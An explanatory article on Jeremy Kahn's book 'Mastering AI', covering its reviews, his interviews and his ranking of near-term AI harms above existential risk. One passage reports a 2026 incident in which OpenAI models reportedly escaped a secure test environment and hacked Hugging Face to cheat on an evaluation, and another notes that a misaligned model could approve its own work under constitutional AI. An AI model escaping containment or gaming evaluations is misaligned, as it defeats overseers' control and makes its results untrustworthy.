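# How Jeremy Kahn's "Mastering AI" was reviewed and how he defended it in interviews

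## What does "Mastering AI" argue, and how much of it is about extinction?

*Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future* is a 2024 book by the journalist Jeremy Kahn about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to people's minds, jobs and societies. He wrote it for general readers after ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI a subject of everyday conversation. The book takes a position in a long-running dispute about which of AI's dangers deserve attention first. Some people worry mostly about near-term harms from AI systems already in use, such as fraud, misinformation, biased decisions, lost skills and lower wages. Others worry mostly about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Kahn thinks both are real but puts near-term harms first, and he explained his views on podcasts and on stage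 in the months after publication.

Kahn (2024) writes in *Mastering AI* that he has covered AI since 2016. He started at Bloomberg and continued at the business magazine Fortune, which he rejoined in 2019 and where he is AI editor, according to his Fortune profile, *Jeremy Kahn*. On the Pioneers of AI podcast episode *Debunking AI myths*, he recalled that a January 2023 cover story on OpenAI led people to tell him he should write a book, and that he wanted to write a broad one. On Data Radicals, the podcast of the data company Alation, he called the result a primer for a non-technical audience and said he had been looking about five years ahead. In his publication-day newsletter, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, Kahn (2024) lists among his interviewees Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI laboratories.

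### Superpowers, on conditions

Kahn's introduction argues that AI differs from the telephone and the car in three ways. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or writing, and may help people invent later technologies. It is also spreading unusually fast, which leaves less time to decide how to govern it. And it competes with human intelligence, which people think makes them special. At an event that Fortune (2024) recorded, Kahn said that humans have always lived alongside stronger animals but never defined themselves by their strength.

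Kahn then argues that AI "can grant us all superpowers" if people make the right design choices and governments adopt the right policies. Most of these superpowers are more of what people already have, such as faster work, a tutor for every student and new medicines. Most of his argument is about the conditions. He calls the path to this outcome narrow, and he cares most that AI be designed to complement people, not replace them. He wants workers to be the software's teammates and do more than inspect its output.

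Kahn's opening chapter explains why AI researchers have tended to aim to replace people. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. Kahn calls the test "AI's original sin" because it rewards deception and led generations of researchers to judge software by whether it could match people at a task. He borrows an alternative from the technology writer John Markoff, which is to treat software as having different abilities that add to human ones. In the newsletter, he accordingly proposes that benchmarks measure how well people perform with AI instead of pitting AI against them. He also recommends a targeted robot tax on firms that replace workers with automation.

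Some of the dangers, Kahn says, get too little attention next to stories about the end of democracy or of the world. Chief among these is the effect on human thinking. People who lean on AI may lose memory, critical judgment and the ability to write, and Kahn regards writing as a large part of thinking. He also fears that AI will push empathy out of the decisions where it belongs. (He adds a third neglected danger, that AI will deepen divisions of race and class.)

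Kahn also tells the history of the argument about empathy, through Joseph Weizenbaum, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 Weizenbaum finished Eliza, a chatbot that imitated a psychoanalyst by matching what users typed to scripted replies or turning their own words into a question. Eliza's code was simple, but people confided in it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Dismayed, Weizenbaum came to believe that a machine without lived experience could have no real empathy, and that people should bar it from certain decisions however capable it became. Kahn largely agrees. He calls empathy "the bedrock of our morality" and doubts that AI will ever have it. His most important recommendation, he writes in the newsletter, is that human judgment must stay central in policing, war, lending and welfare.

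In the introduction, Kahn warns that humans may soon lose their place as the planet's leading intelligence, then writes two pages later that AI mostly imitates thought and probably always will. These claims seem slightly at odds, but both could be true, since a machine might outperform people without understanding anything. A reader who remembers only the point about imitation may find the extinction chapter less worrying than they should, because a system can do enormous damage without feelings or real understanding.

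### Fifteen pages out of 248

Kahn starts the book with the individual mind and moves outward to relationships, work and the economy, then culture, science and politics, and finally extinction. The table of contents gives the first page of every chapter, so readers can work out how much space each subject gets.

| Subject | Chapters | Pages | Share of 248 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and history of AI | Introduction, 1 | 38 | 15% |
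| Thinking and relationships | 2–3 | 29 | 12% |
| Jobs, companies and the economy | 4–6 | 53 | 21% |
| Education, art, science and medicine | 7–9 | 60 | 24% |
| Climate and sustainability | 10 | 12 | 5% |
| Trust and democracy | 11 | 20 | 8% |
| War | 12 | 17 | 7% |
| Extinction | 13 | 15 | 6% |
| Conclusion | – | 4 | 2% |

The chapter on extinction takes up six percent of the book, slightly less than the average chapter. The thirteen chapters average 18 pages, and two are shorter than this one. Its length doesn't show how important it is to the book's argument, and its position just before the conclusion could make it a climax or an afterthought. The six percent also leaves out some catastrophes that wouldn't require a superhuman machine. In the introduction, Kahn mentions AI-assisted bioweapons and says that automating decisions about nuclear weapons could be "world-ending".

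Chapter 13 takes its title, "Lights Out for All of Us", from a warning by Altman. Its subject depends on two terms that Kahn defined at the Fortune event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as smart as a human, and superintelligence is a system smarter than all of humanity combined. Kahn explained to Alation that the two are linked by the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a system that reaches human level begins to improve itself and its abilities then grow at an accelerating rate.

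His use of "AGI" shifts a little. On Pioneers of AI it meant a system with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. He told Alation that a real AGI would also have to learn about as efficiently as a person does, without the mass of examples that current systems need, and he conceded that the field has never defined the term well. A stricter definition pushes back any forecast of when AGI will arrive. The first chapter uses a third term, "singularity", for the moment when a single system equals or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task. Kahn wrote in 2024 that many doubted the moment was at hand but that it was closer than ever. The headline of his Fortune feature of 21 November 2026, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), is much less tentative, though there the word refers to Silicon Valley leaders' view that AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up.

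The blogger Bob Morris's review, also titled *Mastering AI*, lists some of what the fifteen pages cover. Kahn recounts the views of the writer Vernor Vinge, who expected self-improving machines to be extremely hard to control, and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people and machines to work ever more closely together, with mostly good results. Pages 232 to 235 carry the label "Out of Alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Pages 237 to 239 cover constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, and the chapter closes with "A Place of Greater Safety" on pages 242 to 244.

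Kahn described constitutional AI at some length to Alation. In this method, Anthropic gives its model a written set of principles, and the model checks its own answers against them. He thought it worked fairly well, though not every time, and was more troubled by who writes the principles. He said that when Anthropic polled Americans, about two thirds agreed on a general set and the rest vehemently disagreed. So at least some of the chapter concerns remedies, and the one he knew best raises a political problem as well as a technical one.

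Kahn ranks the dangers explicitly in his newsletter of 9 July 2024, which makes it better evidence of his priorities than the page count. He first lists weakened minds and social skills, lower wages, concentrated corporate power, fraud, cybercrime, misinformation, damage to democracy and tension between the United States and China, and says that existing technology already poses all these risks. He then turns to superintelligence, where he sees a "remote—but not completely nonexistent—chance" of an existential threat. He writes that it would be wise to put some effort into removing that risk, but that this should not distract from AI's more immediate problems or crowd out work on them.

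### Where he made the case, and to whom

Kahn's first recorded conversation about the book was with his boss, Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief. She interviewed him at the Fortune event, and the magazine released the video as *Do you trust OpenAI?* (2024). The rest of the title is Kahn's reply, "No, and none of us should", so the setting did not make him soft on the companies he covers. However, his interviewer had an interest in the book doing well.

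Satyen Sangani, who hosts Data Radicals, is Alation's chief executive. He was also on the program for Fortune Brainstorm AI Singapore, which Kahn advertised in the same newsletter that launched the book. Rana el Kaliouby, the computer scientist who hosts Pioneers of AI, opened her episode by listing an AI takeover among the popular misconceptions. *The Risks of Too Much AI* is an episode of a podcast that MIT Sloan Management Review makes with the consulting firm BCG, where one of the two hosts, Shervin Khodabandeh, is a senior partner. Keen, who calls himself a perennial techno-pessimist, might have been the exception among the hosts, but he introduced Kahn as fair and balanced.

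Tammy Haddad's interview for the Washington AI Network is harder to judge because only summaries of it are in print. The episode page, *Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor and author of the new book* (2024), lists a lightning round on which companies lead the race to AGI. Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) reports that Kahn called for government action on lethal autonomous weapons. Matt Turck's MAD Podcast episode, *An inside look at "Mastering AI"* (2024), runs 49 minutes. The British dates below come from Bedford Square Publishers' page, *Mastering AI*.

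| Date | Publication or appearance | Host | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | US hardcover, Simon & Schuster | – | – |
| 12 July 2024 | Fortune video of the live event | Alyson Shontell | Yes |
| 18 July 2024 | MAD Podcast | Matt Turck | In the Metacast app |
| 1 August 2024 | UK hardback and ebook, Bedford Square Publishers | – | – |
| 7 September 2024 | Washington AI Network | Tammy Haddad | No, summaries only |
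| 9 October 2024 | Pioneers of AI | Rana el Kaliouby | Yes, automatic |
| Autumn 2024, before the US election | Data Radicals, Alation | Satyen Sangani | Yes |
| 2024 | Me, Myself, and AI, MIT Sloan Management Review | Sam Ransbotham and Shervin Khodabandeh | Yes |
| Undated | Keen On America | Andrew Keen | No, description only |
| 27 March 2025 | UK paperback, Bedford Square Publishers | – | – |

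These are good sources for what Kahn thinks but weaker tests of it, especially on extinction, which his hosts seldom raised. At the Fortune event, an audience member brought it up in the last question, and Kahn's answer took about a minute and a half of the 27-minute session. When el Kaliouby asked what worried him most, Kahn named companies paying to shape what chatbots tell people, political disinformation, and the chatbots' persuasiveness. Sangani asked when AGI and superintelligence might arrive, but after Kahn answered, he moved on to Fortune's plans for covering AI without asking what either would mean for human survival.

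## Did reviewers and readers find the book balanced?

Most reviewers found *Mastering AI* balanced, and nearly all the professional praise for its balance is about how Kahn handles AI's benefits and dangers. Whether he weighs near-term harms fairly against existential risk is a separate question, which was disputed mostly on Goodreads, a website where members rate and review books.

### Benefits against dangers

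Two trade reviews, short notices that help booksellers and librarians decide what to order, came out in May 2024, two months before the book went on sale. The unsigned reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2024) called it "shrewd" and praised Kahn for "striking a balance between bullishness and caution". As a hopeful example, the reviewer cites an AI tutor that the online education platform Khan Academy built to question students as Socrates would, which could help disadvantaged children who get no other help outside class. As a cautionary one, the reviewer cites crime-prediction software that picked up racial bias from its data. Kahn wants developers to make equality an explicit goal alongside accuracy. The reviewer also thought Kahn levelheaded about AI's limits, such as its inability to produce anything novel without a lot of human input.

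The Kirkus Reviews (2024) reviewer similarly called Kahn a reliable guide who weighs the pros and cons in a "plainspoken, fair-minded way", but doubted that anyone could carry out his remedies. Here too, each advantage is paired with a drawback. AI could create powerful new medicines or terrible bioweapons, and it could widen access to education while weakening people's ability to think creatively and with empathy.

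Neither reviewer mentions superintelligence or extinction. The closest either comes to discussing catastrophe is bioweapons, which are a different problem from the one in Kahn's last chapter, Chapter 13. That chapter is largely about machines that people can't control, whereas a person who uses AI to make a weapon intends the harm.

Reviewers who wrote for managers had much the same focus. In *What Business Leaders Need To Know About Artificial Intelligence*, Jacobson (2024) recommended the book to every business leader for its treatment of AI's benefits and "potentially chilling dangers". getAbstract, which sells book summaries, gave it an editorial rating of 9 out of 10. The Center for Human Capital Innovation (2025), a training firm, called it part celebration and part cautionary tale in a review for executives. Only the blogger Morris discussed superintelligence.

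| Reviewer | Date | Dangers named | Superintelligence or extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkus Reviews | 4 May 2024 | Bioweapons, weaker creativity and empathy | No |
| Publishers Weekly | 8 May 2024 | Racial bias in policing software | No |
| Jacobson | July 2024 | Inequality, lower wages, damage to democracy, weaker thinking and memory | No |
| Center for Human Capital Innovation | 13 May 2025 | Misinformation, bias, lost privacy, inequality, lost skills, energy costs | No |
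| getAbstract | Undated | Lost human abilities, harm to jobs, trust, privacy and democracy | No |
| Morris | Undated | Superintelligence that people can't control, racial bias in law enforcement | Superintelligence |

Morris quotes two passages from Chapter 13. One is about Vinge, who expected consciousness to arrive with the intelligence explosion. Unlike Irving J. Good, an earlier theorist of superintelligence, Vinge thought a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The other is about Kurzweil, who thought people and machines might collaborate through direct links between brains and computers. Morris doesn't ask which of them is right or whether Kahn treats them fairly. He then lists the passages he valued most and calls the book a "brilliant, substantial contribution to the business world".

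Keen meant a different kind of balance when he introduced Kahn on his podcast as fair and balanced. In an earlier episode, he had argued about the AI boom with Keith Teare, the publisher of That Was The Week. Teare thinks AI is about to change everything, while Keen compared Wall Street's enthusiasm to the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip mania. Keen joked that if the two of them met in the middle they would turn into Kahn, who is neither an ideological techno-optimist nor a pessimist. But their disagreement was largely about whether investors were overrating the technology, so someone halfway between them could hold almost any view on the risk of human extinction from AI.

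Lack of space explains some of the silence about extinction, since a trade reviewer has a couple of hundred words to cover thirteen chapters. The publisher's description of the book may also have contributed. On Goodreads and Audible, it lists the dangers as inequality, lower wages, misinformation, bias and damage to people's minds, but doesn't mention extinction. Jacobson, who thanks the publisher for an advance copy, repeats much of this description almost word for word. There is no evidence that the trade reviewers also relied on it, and anyone who opened the book would have come across the subject early, since Kahn writes in the introduction that a future superintelligence "could even pose a threat to our species".

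Whatever the reason, these reviews can't support Kahn's decision to put near-term harms first. The reviewers never considered it.

### Readers on the ending

By April 2026, 396 people had rated the book on Goodreads, giving it an average of about 3.9 stars. Of these, 102 gave it five stars, 184 gave four, 89 gave three, 18 gave two and 3 gave one. These ratings are favorable, but we can't tell from them what readers thought about extinction. One reader who doubted that AI would wipe out humanity gave the book four stars, and another who found Kahn's scenarios realistic gave it four and a half.

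The written reviews are more useful. Goodreads displayed 30 of the 49 on the book's page, and about a dozen of those 30 mention catastrophe. They are good evidence of the reactions Kahn provoked, but poor evidence of how common each reaction was, because the writers all chose to read the book and post about it.

Four readers thought the later chapters too catastrophic or too speculative. One saw "a strong bias toward catastrophic outcomes", especially on regulation and war, and complained that Kahn repeats his conclusions over several pages. This reader also made a good point about Kahn's warning that AI could make military decisions less responsible and less accountable: people already behave irresponsibly in war, so he should compare the machines with real commanders, not ideal ones. Another reader liked that Kahn began by separating AI that acts on its own from AI that works as a copilot,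 helping a person who still makes the decisions, but thought he then lumped every kind of AI together, as if the models behind chatbots would be managing killer drones. The other two complained more broadly, one about too much war and doomsday at the very end and the other about "AI Doomerism" and scenarios from movie plots.

These readers were objecting to war at least as much as to extinction. Kahn's two grimmest chapters fill only about 13% of the book, but they come last, which probably affected what people remembered. Two other readers thought the possible destruction of humanity was half of the book's message. One said that AI is great in any field you like but could also "destroy us humans". The other found it jarring that Kahn's conclusion came down to AI either advancing every part of society or killing everyone. Kahn regards extinction as a remote possibility, but neither reader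 seems to have taken that in.

A few people rejected the extinction scenario itself. The mildest of these critics wrote in October 2025 that mass disruption seemed likely and total extinction less so, and found it hard to stay engaged with the final chapter. This critic partly agreed with Kahn, who also considers extinction less likely than mass disruption.

A software engineer was much harsher in a January 2025 review on the hardcover's Goodreads page. The engineer dismissed talk of human extinction as nonsense from investors who want to get rich while the money is there, and reported that chatbots mostly gave wrong or incomplete answers. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the evidence about chatbots is badly out of date. The suspicion about investors' motives is still more relevant, but a claim can be true even if people profit from it.

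The reader who complained of Doomerism offered the most developed argument against Chapter 13. This reader says AI developers assume that a neural network, the kind of software behind chatbots, will become an AGI or a superintelligence if they make it big enough. The reader thinks they are confusing intelligence with consciousness. A calculation can run on any suitable hardware, but a conscious mind may not be able to. This is a reasonable objection to Vinge, who expected a superintelligence to be conscious. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI is dangerous, because a machine could be extremely capable and hard to control without being conscious.

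The same reader, one of Kahn's sharper critics, took the problem of control seriously. The reader wrote that existing models are already difficult to align and that people have not managed to align one another even with laws, constitutions and ethical codes. The reader also asked who gets to choose an AI system's values, citing Google's Gemini, which produced inaccurate images because of its developers' choices. Kahn had a similar worry about who writes the principles in constitutional AI.

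Other readers defended the scenarios. In September 2025, one disagreed with the complaints about a "doom" mindset, saying that what Kahn described was very realistic given what AI could already do and how fast it was changing. Another admitted that the ending got quite scary, but "for good reason". A third praised Kahn for avoiding both doom and utopia, in a review posted within two months of the one that accused him of a catastrophic bias. The differences in opinion may partly reflect what people had read before. The reader who praised his restraint compared the book with others that veer into speculative extremes. Another, who welcomed the detailed treatment of dangers, including existential risks, compared it with the more optimistic books of Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

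One reader thought Kahn was hiding how worried he was, and said he tried "valiantly but unsuccessfully" to cover "gleeful cries of caution" with forced optimism about AI's benefits. A later, more sympathetic reviewer similarly said that Kahn wants to be optimistic but that his analysis is alarming. This reviewer feared that bosses would fire people and that the public would stop thinking, so a reader could find Kahn too cheerful without giving extinction much thought.

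None of the readers who raised the subject said that Kahn gives extinction too little space. Those who criticized Chapter 13 either wanted less of it or doubted its claims. This may just reflect who buys a general survey by a business journalist, since people who already think AI is likely to kill everyone have more specialized books to read. One Audible listener did say that Kahn overestimates most of the risks and underestimates "the real risks", but didn't specify which ones those were.

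### No expert review of Chapter 13

The Kirkus Reviews critic thought the book would suit specialists as well as general readers, but any review by a specialist is hard to find. Searches turned up no reviews in national newspapers or academic journals, or on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who work on existential risk often discuss books. They also turned up no review by a prominent critic of existential-risk claims, though one may exist. Bedford Square Publishers, which published the book in Britain, quotes only Publishers Weekly under "Reviews" on its page for the book, though it would have had every reason to quote a positive newspaper review too.

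The same page carries three endorsements from well-known authors. Ashlee Vance calls the book "easily the best exploration to date on the perils and promise of AI", Bethany McLean calls it a must-read, and Brad Stone calls it timely and urgent. These are promotional quotations rather than reviews, and publishers print only the flattering ones, so they don't show how many people were unimpressed. All three endorsers are business journalists, not AI researchers, and have worked for Fortune or Bloomberg, as Kahn has. Library Journal's *Current Events* also listed the book among titles due in July 2024, but it was announcing the book to librarians, not assessing it.

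No expert has publicly tested the claims in Chapter 13. A researcher in AI safety could have asked what might slow an intelligence explosion and what basis Kahn had for the word "remote". Constitutional AI also deserved scrutiny, since it might not restrain a system much smarter than the people who wrote its principles. A critic of existential-risk claims would have begun by asking whether superintelligence is a clear enough idea to plan for, and whether Kahn relied too heavily on the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

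## Why did Kahn put present harms ahead of existential risk?

At the Fortune event in July 2024, an audience member asked how to stop devices from becoming smarter than people and having "their own internet". Kahn took this as a question about existential risk. He first said that superintelligence was "a ways off", although AGI might arrive within a decade (Fortune, 2024). He was optimistic that people would find ways to control some of these systems. He found it harder to imagine controlling a superintelligence, and thought nobody should build one before working out how. He believed the only way to prevent anyone from doing so was to know what companies were doing, so he wanted regulators to monitor them and limit what they may build.

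Kahn then said that the risk wasn't huge but wasn't nonexistent, so it would be prudent to spend some money and have some smart people work on it. He didn't want this to crowd out "the near term risks that are here today", a point he also made in his publication-day newsletter.

A few months later he told Alation that he did not expect AGI within five years, mainly because models still needed far more examples than people do to learn a subject, and he saw no solution coming soon. He compared AGI to self-driving cars, which had always seemed to be ten years away while driver assistance steadily improved. He thought AI would gain autonomy in the same gradual way. He acknowledged that some people at the leading labs were "absolutely convinced" AGI would come within five years, and that some thought two to three years quite possible.

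Together, the two conversations give an argument with four premises:

- The risk that a superintelligence destroys humanity is small but real.
- Superintelligence is far enough away that people have time to learn how to control it.
- Regulators can stop anyone from building one in the meantime.
- Money and attention spent on this risk may come at the expense of near-term harms.

Kahn concludes that near-term harms should come first, with some effort left over for existential risk. All four of his premises are open to challenge, and even if they are true, they don't quite establish his ranking.

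### A small chance of an immense loss

A small risk can deserve more effort than a large one if the potential loss is great enough. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on risk assessment, takes its title from this principle. It responds to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

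Kahn didn't put a number on the risk in either conversation, so we can't do this calculation for him. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction. Anyone who accepts that figure will find it hard to call the risk remote.

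A good reply to this, which Kahn didn't make, is that effort should go where it does some good, and people know much more about reducing fraud or biased lending than about controlling a machine that doesn't exist yet. This would justify putting more effort into near-term harms now, even if the risk of extinction were fairly high. But the reply gets weaker as researchers find useful work to do on controlling such machines.

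Kahn's remedy is also surprisingly strong for a risk he calls small. A government that forbids companies to build something needs inspectors, penalties and some way of dealing with foreign competitors. Kahn could defend the limit as a precaution that barely affects companies today, since the banned machine is decades away. That defense is weaker if an AGI could rapidly improve itself in an intelligence explosion, because there might then be very little time between AGI and superintelligence. Regulators would have to step in before AGI, when the limits would stop companies from building things they very much want to build. Kahn was willing to start early, and told Alation that SB 1047, a California bill aimed at AI catastrophes, was a step in the right direction.

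### Who writes the machine's principles?

Kahn's most concrete reason for optimism about controlling AI was constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used to train Claude to check itself against written principles. He said Claude's safeguards were harder to get around than those of other systems, though people still managed it. He thought the method would matter even more for AI agents, which act in the world as well as answer questions, because a constitution could prohibit certain actions.

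Anthropic polled Americans about the constitution because it had decided that a single company probably shouldn't write it alone. The majority wanted answers that avoided offending minority groups and took more account of the collective. The third who dissented were more libertarian and wanted AI to present information truthfully even if it offended someone. Kahn expected similar disagreements between countries, since some cultures are more individualistic than others, and he wondered whether each user could supply a personal constitution. That would settle the political argument, but it would also let people get help making a weapon. Some principles would therefore have to bind everybody, and people would still disagree about who should write them.

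Constitutional AI also has a technical problem because it relies on the model to judge its own work. A model that had learned to pursue something other than its principles might still approve its own work, and people would struggle to check the work of a machine much smarter than they are.

Control also now looks like a problem that needs attention before superintelligence arrives. Kahn's Fortune profile lists a July 2026 story, written with Emily Forlini, about OpenAI's disclosure that its models had secretly broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. These models were far from superintelligent in Kahn's sense.

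### Does talk of extinction crowd out other work?

The crowding-out argument is a claim about how people behave, so it can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the May experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in content. Three groups each read five items, about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. If reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, the group that read about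 it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

They mostly didn't. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated immediate harms than the control group did. Not every study included every rating.

| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
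| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 in February is statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests, and it goes against the crowding-out argument. The only result that supports the argument, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold after the correction (P = 0.051) and didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The extinction stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely.

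This is fairly strong evidence that people who read about extinction don't stop worrying about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about how budgets and lawmakers' time are divided. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups, and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Kahn was mostly concerned about practical work on near-term harms, which the experiments didn't measure.

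Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that until September 2026, politicians who debated AI regulation at all talked about data centers, jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties, not about rogue AI killing people. If he is right, existential risk hadn't taken over the political agenda in the two years after his warning. He also wrote that regulation had mostly stalled. So near-term harms led to little legislation even though they had most of the politicians' attention, which suggests that competition from existential risk wasn't the main obstacle.

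Then warnings of extinction from current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind dominated the news for a week, and the argument that such warnings crowd out present harms came back almost immediately. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI war machines while tech executives get rich. The months after September 2026 will test the crowding-out argument better than anything in 2024 did, because extinction risk now competes with other issues for lawmakers' time.

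Putting present harms first might also be good tactics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilized people for long. They tested messages about jobs, relationships and mental health on 1,063 people and found that such messages raise public concern. They wrote ten months before the warnings of September 2026, which did get a response from politicians and chief executives. It is unclear whether the public will stay interested.

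Work on present harms and work on existential risk needn't always compete. At the Fortune event, Kahn also said he wanted regulators to oversee companies because the profit motive can conflict with what society wants. An agency with the power to inspect AI labs could look for both kinds of danger.

### Autonomous weapons and total war

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are hard to place in Kahn's ranking. They are a near-term harm because armies are already deploying some of the technology, but Kahn also thinks they could make wars much larger. He told Washington AI Network that the spread of AI warfare was "truly terrifying". Given what armies were using in Ukraine and some of what had happened in Gaza, he thought the world was very close to the doomsday scenarios human rights campaigners had feared for decades.

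He explained the danger of autonomous weapons to Alation through the idea of total war, in which a whole society mobilizes and the home front becomes a target. The Second World War was probably the last one for the United States, he said, whereas Iraq and Afghanistan were limited conflicts. If machines replace most of the soldiers at the front, an army can destroy them, but its enemy may not care much as long as it can send more. When people fly drones remotely, the army can at least attack the operators, but autonomous weapons have none. So the army looks for targets behind the front, such as the enemy's political leaders, weapons factories, chip production and AI training sites. This moves each side toward total war, even if neither wanted one at the start.

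When Sangani suggested that Israel's campaigns against Hezbollah and Hamas might be an example, Kahn mostly disagreed. Israel had set out to eliminate Hamas, so it had a political reason to attack the group's leaders. In Kahn's scenario, countries attack each other's leaders because so few people are left to fight at the front.

This is a plausible mechanism, but Kahn offered no case in which it had happened. It depends on the machines being cheap and easy to replace. If a country could build only a few hundred, losing them would weaken it, and its enemy could win at the front. Countries also bombed one another's factories long before AI, so it's hard to say how much difference autonomy would make. Fear of retaliation, especially from a nuclear power, might also deter countries from attacking each other's capitals.

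If Kahn is right, though, the military AI he regards as an urgent present danger could also lead to a catastrophe on the scale he treats as remote, even without superintelligence. Some of the readers who complained of doom treated the chapters on war and extinction as one subject, with some justification. Lennard counts AI war machines among the existing harms that talk of apocalypse obscures, but by Kahn's reasoning they could also cause one.

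Kahn wanted governments to act on lethal autonomous weapons, but they have shown little sign of the cooperation this would take. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little prospect of an arms control agreement.

### The forecast in late 2026

Kahn's five-year window ends in autumn 2029, so his AGI forecast could still prove correct. Expectations at the leading labs have moved against his forecast, though not steadily. In April 2025, Hassabis had a timeline of five to ten years, according to *AI industry ‘timelines’ to human-like AGI are getting shorter* (Kahn, 2025). That August, Fortune (2025) reported that the "AGI fever" was breaking. But by October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by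 autumn 2029 at the latest.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has for years estimated a roughly 50% chance of AGI by 2028. But his standard for AGI is lower than Hassabis's. Legg means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, while Hassabis means one with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both also stand to benefit if AGI seems close, since their company is trying to build it. The shortest forecast Kahn heard in 2024 was two years, and that time has passed without any agreement that AGI is here.

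Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, after an interviewer defined it as an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, rejected the claim. He wrote that models still made up facts, struggled with long-term planning and couldn't learn from experience as people do. He cited a framework by Legg and other DeepMind researchers, who list ten mental faculties and suggest that an AGI should at least match the median person in all of them. He also described ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals for themselves. The test measures something close to the efficient learning he had told Alation an AGI would need.

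But AI has become extremely capable without meeting this standard. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and Kahn wrote that the field was transformed overnight. Kahn may be right that inefficient learning delays AGI, but it has held AI back much less than his comparison with self-driving cars suggested, since they had no such sudden advance. Existential risk depends more on what a system can do than on whether it counts as AGI.

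Kahn wrote in the April 2025 newsletter that his prediction of no mass unemployment assumed no AGI within five years, and that shorter timelines ought to make AI safety more important. Instead, many companies seemed to be paying less attention to it. Google had released a model without a key safety report, and OpenAI had reportedly cut some testers' time from weeks or months to a few days. Kahn called this a market failure and doubted that the US government would correct it, because the government wanted to reach AGI before China. His doubt undercuts the premise that regulators can stop anyone from building a superintelligence. He concluded that we might just have to hope the companies' timelines were wrong.

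In his 2026 articles, Kahn focuses much more on losing control of AI. He and Forlini called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" in a July headline. By September, Kahn described the air as "electric with possibility" for regulation. A month later, in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, Kahn (2026) considered making AI companies pay for harm even when they hadn't been careless, but warned that this might not work and could hold back open-source AI. He doesn't appear to have reversed his ranking outright. But anyone who accepts both Hassabis's new forecast and Kahn's reasoning from April 2025 should give existential risk much more weight than Kahn does in *Mastering AI*.

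## How did he answer doubts about jobs, human skills and regulation?

The Kirkus Reviews critic found Kahn fair-minded but thought the book's key weakness was practical. Kahn wants "Goldilocks" solutions that restrain AI neither too much nor too little, but the critic couldn't see how anyone would devise them or carry them out. Kahn gives government a role, but political institutions have so far handled technology poorly. He also hints that a social consensus could form around limits on AI, an idea the critic called "more hopeful than realistic".

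Kahn doesn't seem to have answered the review directly, but his interviewers raised similar doubts. His advice on protecting human skills is the most convincing, partly because a person or company can follow it without anyone else's agreement. His plans for jobs and regulation depend much more on governments.

### Bookkeepers with copilots

At the Fortune event, Kahn called the idea of mass unemployment "a complete red herring". He was a little more careful on the MAD Podcast, where he added that there might be a lot of disruption, and in a summary of his main ideas in *Why We Need a Robot Tax* (Kovnat, 2024), where he said AI would not cause mass unemployment, "at least not anytime soon".

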